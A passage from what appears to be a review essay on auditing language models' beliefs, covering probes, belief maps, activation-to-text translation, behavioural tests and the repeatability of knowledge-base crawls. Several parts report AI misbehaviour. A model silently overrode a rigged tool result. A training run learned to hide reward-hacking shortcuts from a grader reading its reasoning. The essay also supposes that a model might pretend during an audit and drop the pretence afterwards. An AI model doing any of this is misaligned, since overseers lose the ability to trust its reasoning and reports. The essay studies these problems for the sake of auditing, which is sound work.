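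The .887 in the table weakens the case for probes. The model always scored "yes" above "no" as the next word, but usually by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid. Villuri and colleagues raised the margin required to count an answer as "yes", using other structures to choose the new threshold, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect. So an auditor could have recovered most of the hidden information from the output scores or by writing a better prompt.

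The probe's advantage almost disappeared in a larger model, Qwen3-8B, where the AUC was .989 for the probe and .980 for the output scores. The gap was larger on a second task, in which the small model read a list of moves on a grid and judged a claim about the final position. On short paths, the probe had an AUC of .70 and the output scores .59. On long paths, which the model couldn't follow, the AUCs were .58 and .54. The probe's low score on long paths is reassuring, because a probe that found the right answer there would probably be solving the problem itself.

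### Hidden beliefs in games and forecasts

Games provide a cleaner comparison between activations and reports, since the researchers know what is hidden from the player. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on three:

- a repeated two-player game, in which the model must infer how its opponent chooses between two actions
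- a form of poker with three players and 20 cards
- *The Chameleon*, in which every player but one knows a secret word, and the others try to identify the one who doesn't.

The researchers trained linear probes on the activations just before the model chose its move, and separately asked the model in words about the same hidden facts. The probes did better in four of five comparisons, which used 800 trials for the repeated game, 400 for poker and 230 for *The Chameleon*. The exception was the secret word, where an ordinary linear probe was unsuitable and they used a cruder method.

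They also checked whether the probes were just doing the inference that the model had failed to do. They trained the same kind of formula on the raw information in the prompt. This formula was almost as good as the probe at estimating how often the opponent chose each action, a task that requires little more than counting. But it did little better than chance at estimating the game's equilibrium, the pair of strategies where neither player gains by switching alone. The activations therefore contained results that the model had computed from the prompt.

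The hidden beliefs were sometimes inaccurate. When the model had to identify the opponent's type from one stated strategy, the larger models' probes were right more than 75% of the time. When it had to combine two strategies for two kinds of round, accuracy fell below 65%. In the repeated game, the probed beliefs changed by about the right amount after each new action at first, but too little in later rounds.

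Forecasting offers a test with real events. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied an eight-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained to predict news. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events to which it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Researchers sort forecasts into bands by confidence and average the gaps:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of forecasts in the band × gap between confidence and accuracy)

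Probes trained to predict whether a forecast would be correct had a much lower calibration error than the model's stated confidence. The same was true for GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For example, if a model is 90% confident in half its forecasts but right in 60% of them, and 50% confident in the rest and right in 50%, its calibration error is ½ × .30 + ½ × 0 = .15.

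Calibration alone is weak evidence of a hidden belief, because anyone with enough past results could also correct the stated figures, for instance by reading every "90%" as 60%. A second test gives stronger evidence. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the prompt and measured how much the forecast changed. The size of this change correlated at .57 with the change in the probe's reading, but only .22 with the change in the model's written reasoning. In 23% of the cases where an article mattered a lot, removing it changed the forecast but not the reasoning. The written reasoning was more reliable when the researchers added misleading articles, whose influence the model concealed in only 2.9% of cases.

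Both studies show that activations can contain better information than a model reports. But the researchers trained the probes to predict the truth and did not train the reports on the same examples. A probe trained this way finds the most accurate estimate that a simple formula can extract from the activations, which Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge need not be a belief in the philosophical sense. This matters to auditors because they are looking for a model's false beliefs.

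### What a probe might be detecting

Probes can succeed by detecting features of the text. The 1,200 logic questions had a fixed form and known answers, but researchers often have a model write its own answers and train a probe to tell the correct ones from the incorrect ones. In that setting, Villuri and colleagues found that ten visible features of the answers predicted correctness on new material at least as well as the probes did. Anyone who offers a probe as evidence of a belief should therefore show that it outperforms a classifier that sees only the text.

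In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested contrast-consistent search and a probe trained on labels, and found that both failed to generalize in basic ways. Probes that worked on plain statements did badly on their negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". If a probe detected truth, adding "not" should have reversed its output.

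They also argue that better engineering may not be enough. Contrast-consistent search looks for a property that either a statement or its negation has, but not both. Truth is such a property, but so is being believed by most people. An auditor needs to tell the two apart when most people are wrong. For example, many people think that antibiotics treat influenza, so a probe that detected popular opinion would give that statement a high score even if the model represented it as false.

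Labels help show that a probe tracks truth only if they include cases where truth and popular opinion disagree, and the probe could still be tracking many other properties, such as whether a textbook would make the statement. Supporters of probes can reply that each alternative is testable. Researchers can collect common misconceptions and see whether the probe classifies them as true or false, or train a model to accept a false statement and check whether the probe detects the change. Levinstein and Herrmann don't conclude that models lack beliefs. Keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text, and they regard it as an open empirical question whether models do so.

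Even a probe that detects truth may find information that the model never uses. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, looked for such a case in Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English. When a prompt assumed a falsehood and asked about something else, the model went along with the falsehood for 18 of 25 facts. When the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model went along with it for between one and four facts. A map asks for beliefs directly, so it could easily miss errors that the model makes when a prompt assumes a falsehood.

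Davide and Collovà then took 25 cases in which the model had repeated a falsehood and erased parts of its activations. Erasing the pattern for the false word restored the correct answer in 11 cases, while erasing a random pattern never did. A linear probe distinguished truth from falsehood with 77% accuracy, but erasing the pattern it relied on never restored the correct answer either. They conclude that a model does not necessarily use the information a probe can detect. The principle is right, but this experiment supports it only weakly, because removing a signal for truth is unlikely to make a model more truthful.

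Strengthening a signal is a better test. Sobotka and colleagues pushed the activations towards a particular belief about the opponent and compared the model's choices with those it made when the belief was true. In the repeated game, the push moved the choices in the right direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, it did no better than chance. The models used what the probes had found to some extent, but often only a little.

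### Looking for a map inside the model

Most truth probes score one statement at a time, so they can't show how a model connects its beliefs. Qin, Cohen and Reddy looked for these connections in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (October 2026). They gave 11 open models short descriptions such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and asked about relationships that the text implied but didn't state. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could usually answer, even when random strings of letters replaced the names.

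To find out how the models stored these relationships, Qin and colleagues used a second prompt, which described Daisy, her daughter Eve and Eve's daughter Fiona. They replaced the activations for the first "Beth" with those for "Eve". If the model had stored "her mother is Daisy" as a fact attached to Eve, it should have named Daisy as Eve's mother. Instead, it put Eve in Beth's place, naming Alice as her mother and treating Carol as her daughter. The model had stored the structure of the family separately from the names.

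They next asked whether the model works out that Alice is Carol's grandmother while reading, or only when someone asks. They prepared two prompts that differed only in the first relationship, which made Beth either Alice's daughter or her mother. They then moved the activations for the second half of one prompt into the other. If the model had worked out Carol's place in the family in advance, those activations would have carried the old answer. In most cases, the model instead combined the first link of one prompt with the second link of the other, which suggests that it stores the links separately and joins them when a question requires it. The exceptions were mainly in family trees.

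This is close to one of Novak's concept maps, so it gives supporters of belief maps some reason to think that triples are a natural format for a model's beliefs. But the links don't have to be consistent with each other. Qin and colleagues found that the models used separate stored entries to get from a name to a place in the family and from a place to a name. They edited only the entries that led back to Alice's name, which created a false memory that worked in one direction. The model then answered that Alice's daughter was Beth, but that Beth's mother was Daisy.

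An auditor who had asked only the first question would have drawn a correct link and missed the false one, which is a reason to ask about important links in both directions. However, the researchers planted this inconsistency, and the study doesn't show how often such cases arise on their own. It also covers only relationships that the model has just read in a prompt, and facts from training may be organized differently. Earlier research cited by Qin and colleagues suggests that models attach facts from training to the entity's name, an arrangement that the experiment with Eve ruled out for facts in the prompt.

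### Translating activations into text

Probes have the same weakness that the GPTKB group sees in benchmarks, because an auditor has to think of a claim such as "antibiotics treat influenza" before testing it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to read activations without choosing the questions first.

The *Jacobian lens* estimates the words that a model's intermediate activations would lead it to say. Davide and Collovà used it to find the pattern for each false word. Its readings contain a lot of noise, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that removes some of it. A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts are related, which is the limitation Chalmers described. *LatentQA* instead trains a language model to answer in sentences when asked open questions about another model's activations. This training requires activations paired with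 questions and answers about them.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train such a translator without those answers. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Their method uses two copies of the model under study. One turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction:

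variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activations)

A score of 0 means that the description was no help, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. The translators reached .6 to .8.

Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The translated activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that figure without saying so. A separate method of tracing the computation supported this.

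The translations often contain false details. For example, the translation for a text about Korean historical records named a source that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the translations for neighboring words. They could check these claims against the text, but they couldn't check claims about what the model believed in the same way. Instead, they tested whether the translations changed as expected when they made a situation look more or less like a test. An auditor who reads in a translation that a model believes antibiotics treat influenza has a reason to investigate, but needs more evidence to conclude that the model believes it.

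Anthropic has nevertheless moved its research in this direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, used to seek a complete account of their mechanisms. That has proved difficult, but translating activations into text has made good progress, and Anthropic now runs some monitors based on tools that do this. Lindsey adds that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

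The update also gives a reason auditors may soon need these tools more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its text reveals less about how it reached an answer. But outside auditors can rarely use these tools on the most capable models because, as Sobotka and colleagues note, companies that sell access to closed models such as GPT-5 don't provide the activations. An auditor with only that access can request a map but can't train a probe.

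## The case that belief shows in what a model does

An auditor who can't read a closed model's activations can still watch what the model does. Some researchers think behavior is the right place to look even when the activations are available. They hold that believing antibiotics treat influenza means being disposed to act and reason as if they did. A model with this belief would recommend antibiotics to a patient with influenza and object to a treatment plan that left them out. Writing "antibiotic, treats, influenza" is only one of many things the belief would lead it to do.

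The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) turned this idea into a definition, which Smolin and Wilder quote. They say a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Philosophers call this position *interpretationism*. Smolin and Wilder don't decide whether it is correct, but they point out that evaluators already rely on such predictions. Deception, for example, means knowingly misleading someone, so an evaluator who accuses a model of deception has to say what the model believed.

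If belief shows in conduct, a belief map is a hypothesis, and an auditor can derive predictions from each link. If the model in the invented example really believes that antibiotics treat influenza, then it should do the following:

- recommend an antibiotic for a patient with influenza and no complications
- approve a prescription of penicillin for influenza when asked to check it
- predict a shorter illness for a patient who takes antibiotics than for one who doesn't.

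A model might draw the link every time and do none of these things, which would suggest that the link came from the format. Another model might leave the link out and still approve the prescription, which would make it more dangerous to patients than the first even though its map looks better.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single degree of belief can explain a model's answers to many different prompts. The models had to judge an unknown fact in each of three subjects: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the hidden-role game *Werewolf* is a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had the higher average result. Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases per subject and gave nine models 16 prompts about each case.

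Three of the prompts asked how likely the fact was, as a number, a range or a point on a five-point scale. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these let the model choose its own standard, and the other 12 set a standard in one of three ways.

| Framing | Example for kidney disease |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 10% |
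| Costs | Missing a case is 9 times as costly as screening a healthy patient |
| Bet | Gain 9 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not |

These three examples are equivalent for anyone who wants the best average result. A bet that gains r points or loses one is worth taking when the probability of winning is above 1 ÷ (r + 1), which is 10% when r is 9. The researchers used values of r that gave thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%.

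They then assumed that each case has one hidden number z, the model's degree of belief, and that each kind of decision depends on it through a simple formula:

probability of acting = σ(a + b × ln(z ÷ (1 − z)))

Here σ is the function that linear probes use to turn a total into a probability. The researchers estimated a and b for each kind of decision from a set of training cases and required b to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. With a = 1.4 and b = 2, for example, a model would screen about 20% of the time at a belief of .2, half the time at .33 and 80% of the time at .5. The formula has to be this simple because, with a flexible enough formula, a single number could encode any pattern of answers, however incoherent, and the test would be meaningless.

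For each new case, they estimated z from the three probability answers and predicted the 13 decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions and predicted the probability answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time and explained roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible formulas made no detectable difference.

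When fitted to only two of the subjects and two of the framings, the formula also predicted the most capable models' decisions in the third framing of the third subject, with an AUC close to 1. A coincidence of wording is a less plausible explanation for this result than it would be for a match between two similar prompts.

### What one stated probability is worth

The study's results support simply asking models what they think. For the best models, the answer to one request for a probability had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. An auditor can therefore predict such a model's decisions almost as well with one direct question, at least for one yes-or-no fact. The study didn't test links between facts, so it gives more reason to trust the statements in a belief map than the links between them.

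The decisions were also closer to statements than to actions. The model picked "Screen this patient" from two options, and its choice affected no patient. Twelve of the 13 decisions mentioned a threshold, a cost or a payoff, and every prompt asked for reasoning first. A capable model could estimate a probability in its reasoning and compare it with the figure in the prompt, which would almost guarantee that its decisions matched its stated probability. An agent working on a task isn't prompted to make that comparison.

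*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) cites research in which models' actions matched their stated confidence much less closely. Their bets, tool use and responses to users who challenged them often contradicted the confidence they had stated separately. The paper also explains that ordinary question-answering tests can't reveal this problem because the answer they score is also the model's statement of its belief, so there is no separate action to compare it with.

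Smolin and Wilder found another reason why a belief stated in one session may not predict what a model does in another. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An auditor investigating one long conversation should therefore ask about the model's beliefs at the end of a copy of that conversation rather than in a fresh session.

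### Defining a concept and using it

Examiners trust a correct definition from a person because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haiku wrongly. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this trust may be misplaced with language models, which can fail in ways no person would. The paper calls a correct definition without the ability to use it *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend.

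The same argument applies to maps. A teacher can reasonably expect a student who draws every link around "antibiotic" correctly to use the concept well, but an auditor needs evidence before expecting the same of a model.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For each concept it defined correctly, a model then had to classify examples, generate examples that met certain conditions, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The *potemkin rate* is the share of these questions that the model got wrong. For classification, the researchers doubled the share, so that random guessing between yes and no would give a rate of 1.

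| Task | Average rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | .55 | .47 (DeepSeek-R1) | .66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generate | .40 | .23 (Claude 3.5) | .62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit | .40 | .29 (Claude 3.5) | .52 (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

Because the rate is doubled, .55 means that models misclassified about 27% of the examples, so they made fewer raw errors here than in the other two tasks. Even so, a model's definition of a concept was a poor guarantee of its performance. Predictions of a model's later answers improved only modestly when it also had to classify some examples correctly to be credited with the concept.

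The claim that no person would fail in this way is less secure, because the researchers didn't give the test to people. They instead give examples of mistakes they think an informed person wouldn't make. Research on students suggests that people also have a gap between what they can state and what they can do. Shavelson and Ruiz-Primo found that students' written answers were only weakly related to how well they carried out an investigation. Some of the models' errors may also be matters of opinion, because experts had to judge which posts from an online forum showed a psychological bias.

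### The same model as producer and judge

GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that it didn't rhyme. A researcher can check for such conflicts without an answer key by having a model produce an example and, in a separate session, judge it. Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often the two disagreed and again doubled that share to get a score. It was .64 for GPT-4o and .61 for Claude 3.5, but only .04 for DeepSeek-R1 and .03 for o3-mini, both of which reason at length before answering.

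*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) developed this into 12 tests and applied them to ten models and 491 concepts. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to give an example and list attributes that were true of it. It chose the six-yard line on a soccer field and described it as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important. When it later judged the same example, it said that not all the attributes applied.

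The researchers adjusted each score for lucky agreement:

adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement by chance)

A model that agrees with itself 80% of the time on a yes-or-no test scores (.8 − .5) ÷ .5 = .6. On average, the ten models scored .89 when they judged a single valid example of their own, but .60 when they judged a list of examples. The disagreements were mostly not random. When Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 tests five times each, on average 92% of a test's runs gave its most common result.

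The "dilemma" in the title comes from the finding that models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more doctor-confirmed mistakes in medical advice. Among models with the same accuracy on medical exam questions, a 0.1 higher adjusted agreement score was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. This pattern appeared only in comparisons between models. A given model was not noticeably more prone to mistakes on the concepts it applied most consistently.

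With only ten models, some other difference between them could explain the pattern, such as how readily they approve answers. The relationship became much weaker when the researchers removed a test in which the model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. A model that approves incomplete reasoning would look consistent on many of the tests, and might also give medical advice that omits a safety warning. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated consistency from a tendency to say yes. An auditor who asks a model to check its own map faces the same problem, since the model may approve the map because it tends to say yes.

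### From a stated belief to a move

An agent can go wrong because it misjudges its situation, because it wants the wrong result, or because its action doesn't follow from what it believes and wants. Okcu and colleagues tried to separate these causes in 200 runs of gpt-oss-20b through their grid of walls, where the model had to collect a key and unlock a door to reach the goal. They used probes to estimate where the model represented itself as being, and used its moves to infer how much it valued each position. They then calculated a *belief-action gap* for each of 3,194 moves:

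gap = expected value of the best move, given the belief − expected value of the move the model made

Suppose the model is 70% confident that it is in corridor A and 30% that it is in corridor B. Moving up is worth 1 in A and nothing in B, while moving right is worth 2 in B and nothing in A. Moving up has an expected value of .7 and moving right has .6, so a model that moves right has a gap of .1 between its move and the best one. The gap is the same even if the model is actually in B, because the expected values are calculated from the model's belief rather than its true location.

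The average gap was .467 when the model had to move at once and .268 when it reasoned first. This drop is only weak evidence that reasoning brings actions into line with beliefs, because the estimates behind it are weak. For positions the probe hadn't been trained on, it found the model's exact position 35% of the time before reasoning and only 13% after. The inferred values predicted 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, while guessing among four directions would give 25%. If a probe spreads the model's belief over many cells, all four moves can also look equally good, which would shrink the gap even if the model chose no better.

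The model's own reports provide simpler evidence. Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning to see which move it favored, and asked it six questions about its current situation. The favored move changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers went from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, in only 14 of these cases. The model dropped a best move for a worse one in 161 cases, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of them. An auditor with a perfect map of what the model would say about its surroundings would not have known why its favored move changed.

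Still, adding the reports to a forecast of whether the model would soon abandon a good move raised the forecast's precision score from .273 to .334. The improvement is small, but it shows that a model's reports about its situation can carry some information about what it will do next.

Written text could also change the move. The researchers added a sentence to the model's reasoning asserting that its second choice was correct. The model switched to that choice every time when it had been less than 70% sure of its first, and in 62.5% of cases even when it had been at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed the move in 9.6% of cases. Pushing the activations towards a chosen move worked in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push. The model may act on what it has just written, so an auditor should not ask for a map in the same session as the task.

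### Which gaps have narrowed

The gap between the probability a model states and the decision it states has narrowed considerably. The best evidence comes from Smolin and Wilder, who compared weak and strong models on the same prompts. Weaker models, such as Gemma 3 4B, often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the same action under an equivalent threshold. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model for which they report thresholds, showed almost no such difference and came closest to following the standard it was given.

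Agreement between producer and judge hasn't improved so steadily. In the study by Mancoridis and Hitzig, GPT-4o, from 2024, scored near the maximum on several tests about examples and attributes, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on closely related ones. GPT-4o had been the least consistent model in the simpler test a year earlier. So a model's score depends heavily on which test is used, and a trend in one test may not appear in another.

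It is harder to say whether newer models are better at using the concepts they define. The seven models in the potemkin study are two or more generations old. DeepSeek-R1, the only one built to reason at length, did better than DeepSeek-V3 at classifying but worse at editing. The study's rates are therefore a reason to test current models, but they don't estimate how those models perform. The belief-action gap in the grid comes from one small model released in August 2025, so it doesn't show a trend either.

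### Do good maps predict good problem solving?

Teachers, like auditors, care about what the maker of a map does. If a student who draws a good map of electricity is no better at finding the fault in a circuit, the map has measured something of limited use. Shavelson and colleagues collected the evidence available in 1994, including these correlations from a study by Anderson and Huang.

| Measure compared with map scores | Correlation |
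|---|---|
| Essay test on the same unit | .69 |
| Standardized science test | .66 |
| School science grades | .49 |
| General ability test | .74 |

These are substantial correlations for educational tests, but none of the four measures had students solve a practical problem in front of an examiner. The highest correlation is with general ability, and able students may do well on maps, essays and science tests whether or not a map captures how they organize the subject. To show that maps measure more than general ability, researchers would have to test whether, among students of equal ability, those with better maps solve more problems. The weak relationship between written answers and practical work gives some reason to expect a modest result.

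The comparison is easier to make with models. An auditor can take two versions of a model with the same general ability, only one of which draws link 5 in its map, and give both the same hundred patient cases. If both give the same advice, the link made no difference to what patients would hear.

### When the map becomes the exam

Shavelson and colleagues also worried about what would happen if map scores had consequences. They doubted that practice in mapping unrelated topics would carry over to the exam, so teachers would need to have students practice maps in the exam's subject, which comes close to teaching the answers. A teacher could even have students memorize an expert's map, and their high scores would then no longer show how they understood the subject.

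A developer could do the same to a model, even by accident. If regulators published a criterion map for medicine, a developer might train the model until it reproduced every link. The model might learn the medicine, or it might learn only to give those triples when asked for them. Studies that train models on false facts can test how much of a model's behavior such training changes.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) documents a similar effect on written reasoning in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Models in training sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended, and developers penalize this. In this run, the penalty also put pressure on the model's written reasoning.

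| Change over the training run | Result |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model learned to mention shortcuts less while its solutions showed more signs of them. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that exposing the reasoning to grading caused the drop in mentions. Anyone who judged progress by the model's reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

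The model still mentioned 63.6% of its shortcuts at the end, so its reasoning had become less informative but not worthless. The run also concerned admissions of bad behavior rather than factual beliefs, and there is less reward for hiding a belief about influenza. But a developer would create the same incentive by penalizing false links in a map without checking the model's advice. The model could then avoid the penalty by removing "antibiotic treats influenza" from the map while still recommending antibiotics. An auditor can guard against this by testing the model's behavior on cases the developer hasn't seen and keeping the audit's maps out of training.

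### Telling belief apart from goals and skill

Critics of this approach object that what a model does depends on more than its beliefs. A model may recommend penicillin for influenza because it believes that penicillin works, or to please a patient who insists on it. It may also believe, correctly, that penicillin doesn't treat influenza, but fail to recognize the patient's symptoms as influenza. An auditor who sees only the recommendation can't tell which explanation is right.

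Several actions can reveal a model's belief if the auditor changes the goal and keeps the facts the same. Suppose a model declines to screen a patient. It might put the risk of disease at 5% and screen above 10%, or put the risk at 30% and screen above 40%. The auditor can instead tell the model which threshold to use. If the model follows instructions and agrees to screen at thresholds of 5% and 10% but not at 20% or 33.3%, its degree of belief that the patient has the disease must lie between 10% and 20%. In the antibiotic example, the auditor could remove the patient's insistence, or ask for advice to a colleague who has no preference. If the model then stops recommending the antibiotic, its earlier recommendation was probably an attempt to please.

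This works less well when a model doesn't follow the instructed standard. Smolin and Wilder handle that by estimating each model's actual thresholds, but they need the model's stated probabilities to do it. Decisions alone can show that a model considers one patient more likely to be ill than another, but not that it puts the probabilities at 15% and 10%. The researchers have to ask the model for those numbers, so even this careful study of behavior depends partly on self-report.

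The easiest way to separate a lack of skill from a false belief is to simplify the task. When GPT-4o wrote a word that didn't rhyme and then recognized the mistake, it probably understood rhyme but failed at the harder task of finding a word that did. An auditor who saw only the poem might have inferred a false belief about rhyme schemes. Similarly, if a model fails to apply a link during a long consultation but applies it correctly when given the patient's diagnosis, the link is probably sound.

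Changing the goal in the prompt does not help if the model has a goal of its own that affects all its answers. A model that consistently pretended to think influenza was bacterial would recommend antibiotics, bet on them and assign them a high probability of working. Smolin and Wilder's method would find a coherent belief and predict the model's answers well. An interpretationist could reply that a pretense kept up in every situation is no different from a belief. But an auditor sees only the situations in the audit, and the model might drop the pretense once the audit is over.

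## Whether the same model gives the same map twice

If a model gives a different map when asked again, an auditor has to decide what either map describes. The model may hold stable beliefs but word them differently each time, or it may have more beliefs than fit in one answer and list a different selection. It may also have no belief on the subject until someone asks. The four views first disagree over how to explain these differences.

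### Thirty crawls of three subjects

A full GPTKB crawl costs thousands of dollars, so Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, repeated the method on subjects small enough to crawl completely. They chose ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40, a German stock index, and told the model to return an empty list for anything outside the subject. They ran each crawl ten times on GPT-4.1-mini, with the same starting entity, the same prompts and a *temperature* of 0. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each word, and at 0 it should always pick the most probable one.

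All thirty crawls ended on their own. The Babylon crawls produced 1,670 entities and 11,671 triples on average, and the number of entities typically varied by about 12%. The size of the map was therefore fairly repeatable. To compare the contents, Giordano and Razniewski used *Jaccard similarity*:

Jaccard similarity = entities in both runs ÷ entities in at least one run

In their example, one run gives Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and another gives Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk. Of the four distinct names, only Hammurabi appears in both runs, so the similarity is .25. A second measure allows for rewording. It compares meanings numerically, as GPTKB does to merge relations, and counts two names as a match if they score at least .95 out of 1. By this measure, two of the three names in the first run and both names in the second have a match, so the average match rate of the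 two runs is 83.3%.

| What changed between runs | Jaccard similarity of entities | Entities with a close match in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Babylon) | .33 | 58.3% |
| Nothing (*The Big Bang Theory*) | .41 | 61.3% |
| Nothing (DAX 40) | .51 | 69.0% |
| Starting entity (Babylon) | .33 | 57.9% |
| Temperature raised to 1 (Babylon) | .32 | 57.2% |
| Model (Babylon) | .27 | 49.7% |
| Language (Babylon) | .01 | 21.8% |
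| Language, after translation into English | .06 | 28.1% |

The two columns divide by different totals, which makes them look further apart than they are. Two runs of 100 entities that share 50 contain 150 different entities, so their Jaccard similarity is 50 ÷ 150 = .33. For Babylon, then, about half of a run's entities appeared in another run under exactly the same name, and allowing for rewording raised this only to 58.3%. Similarly, of the 1,060 entities in the first Babylon run that were missing from the second, only 152 had a close match there. Different wording therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement between these maps, although Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the model's knowledge is "consistent but variably expressed".

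### Why entities and triples go missing

Giordano and Razniewski looked into 20 of the entities missing from the second run. Five were in that run under a slightly different name, such as "Marduk" for "God Marduk". Ten were missing because the entities that should have led to them were missing too, so the crawl never reached them. The model had left out the relation that led to three more, and had classed the last two as ordinary phrases instead of named entities. One early omission can therefore remove a whole branch of the map, so a missing branch is weak evidence about what the model believes about the entities on it.

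For example, the entity "Celestial Bull" has triples in only two of the ten runs, but the same seven both times. Whether it appears on the map is mostly luck, even though its triples look perfectly stable when it does.

Every run began by asking about Hammurabi, so the path of the crawl can't explain differences in what the model said about him. The model still gave between 14 and 40 triples, and the first two runs gave 32 and 33 but had only seven in common. All 14 triples in the shortest list also appeared in the longest, which suggests that the model often picks from a larger stock of statements. Overall, though, results were less repeatable for obscure entities. On Babylon, Jaccard similarity rose from .22 for entities that Wikidata lacks to .51 for the most popular quarter.

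Triples matter more to an auditor than entities, and they were less stable. The ten Babylon runs produced 53,320 different triples, of which 61% appeared in only one run and 2% in all ten. Giordano and Razniewski's counts imply that a run shared, on average, about 36% of its triples with any other run. These figures count only exact matches, and the model can reword any of a triple's three parts, so the true agreement must be higher.

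Runs differ even at a temperature of 0. *From Document Silos to Process Intelligence* (2026) reports the same problem on a smaller scale. Two attempts to extract entities from one document at temperature 0 produced 83 and 86 entities, and the paper suggests that the online service running the model may introduce variation that temperature doesn't control. Small differences can then grow as the crawl proceeds. This would also explain why raising the temperature to 1 made so little difference.

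### Other languages and other models

Changing the language of the prompt had the largest effect. The Turkish crawl found 412 entities about Babylon, a quarter of the English average, while the Italian one had found 11,759 when the researchers stopped it after 96 hours. The German and French crawls didn't finish either. All three kept producing slight variations on existing entities, such as "government of Elam" and "government of Elam during the Babylonian period" in Italian. Some of the low agreement between languages comes from imperfect translation and from using a different program to compare meanings. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume that a map made in English describes the model's answers in Turkish.

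Three of the five other models also failed to finish. Llama 4 Scout had produced 2.5 million triples after 96 hours, including some about Iraq's central bank, which dates from 1947. DeepSeek-R1 had produced 1.2 million. Teuken, a smaller European model, kept adding the syllable "mu" to a king's name, creating a new entity each time. The size of a map from such a model depends on when the auditor stops it.

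The models that finished agreed with each other almost as well as repeated runs of GPT-4.1-mini did, with 49.7% close matches compared with 58.3%. An auditor who compares one map from each of two models could easily mistake ordinary variation between runs for a difference in beliefs. *LLMpedia* (2026) may have done this to some extent. It crawled three models from the same starting point and found that only 7.3% of subjects appeared in all three collections. Citing Giordano and Razniewski, it rules out noise and attributes the low overlap to real differences in what the models know. But by a rough calculation from their figures, three runs of GPT-4.1-mini on Babylon had only about a fifth of their entities in common. Real differences probably explain much of the gap between a fifth and 7.3%, but measuring how much would require repeating LLMpedia's crawl on each model.

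### What combining runs keeps and discards

One remedy is to keep only the entities that recur across runs. Giordano and Razniewski listed the entities that appeared in all of runs 1 to 3, did the same for runs 4 to 6 and 7 to 9, and compared the three lists. Close matches rose from 58.3% to 75%. The lists had 689, 564 and 671 entities, so they left out about 60% of the entities in a single run.

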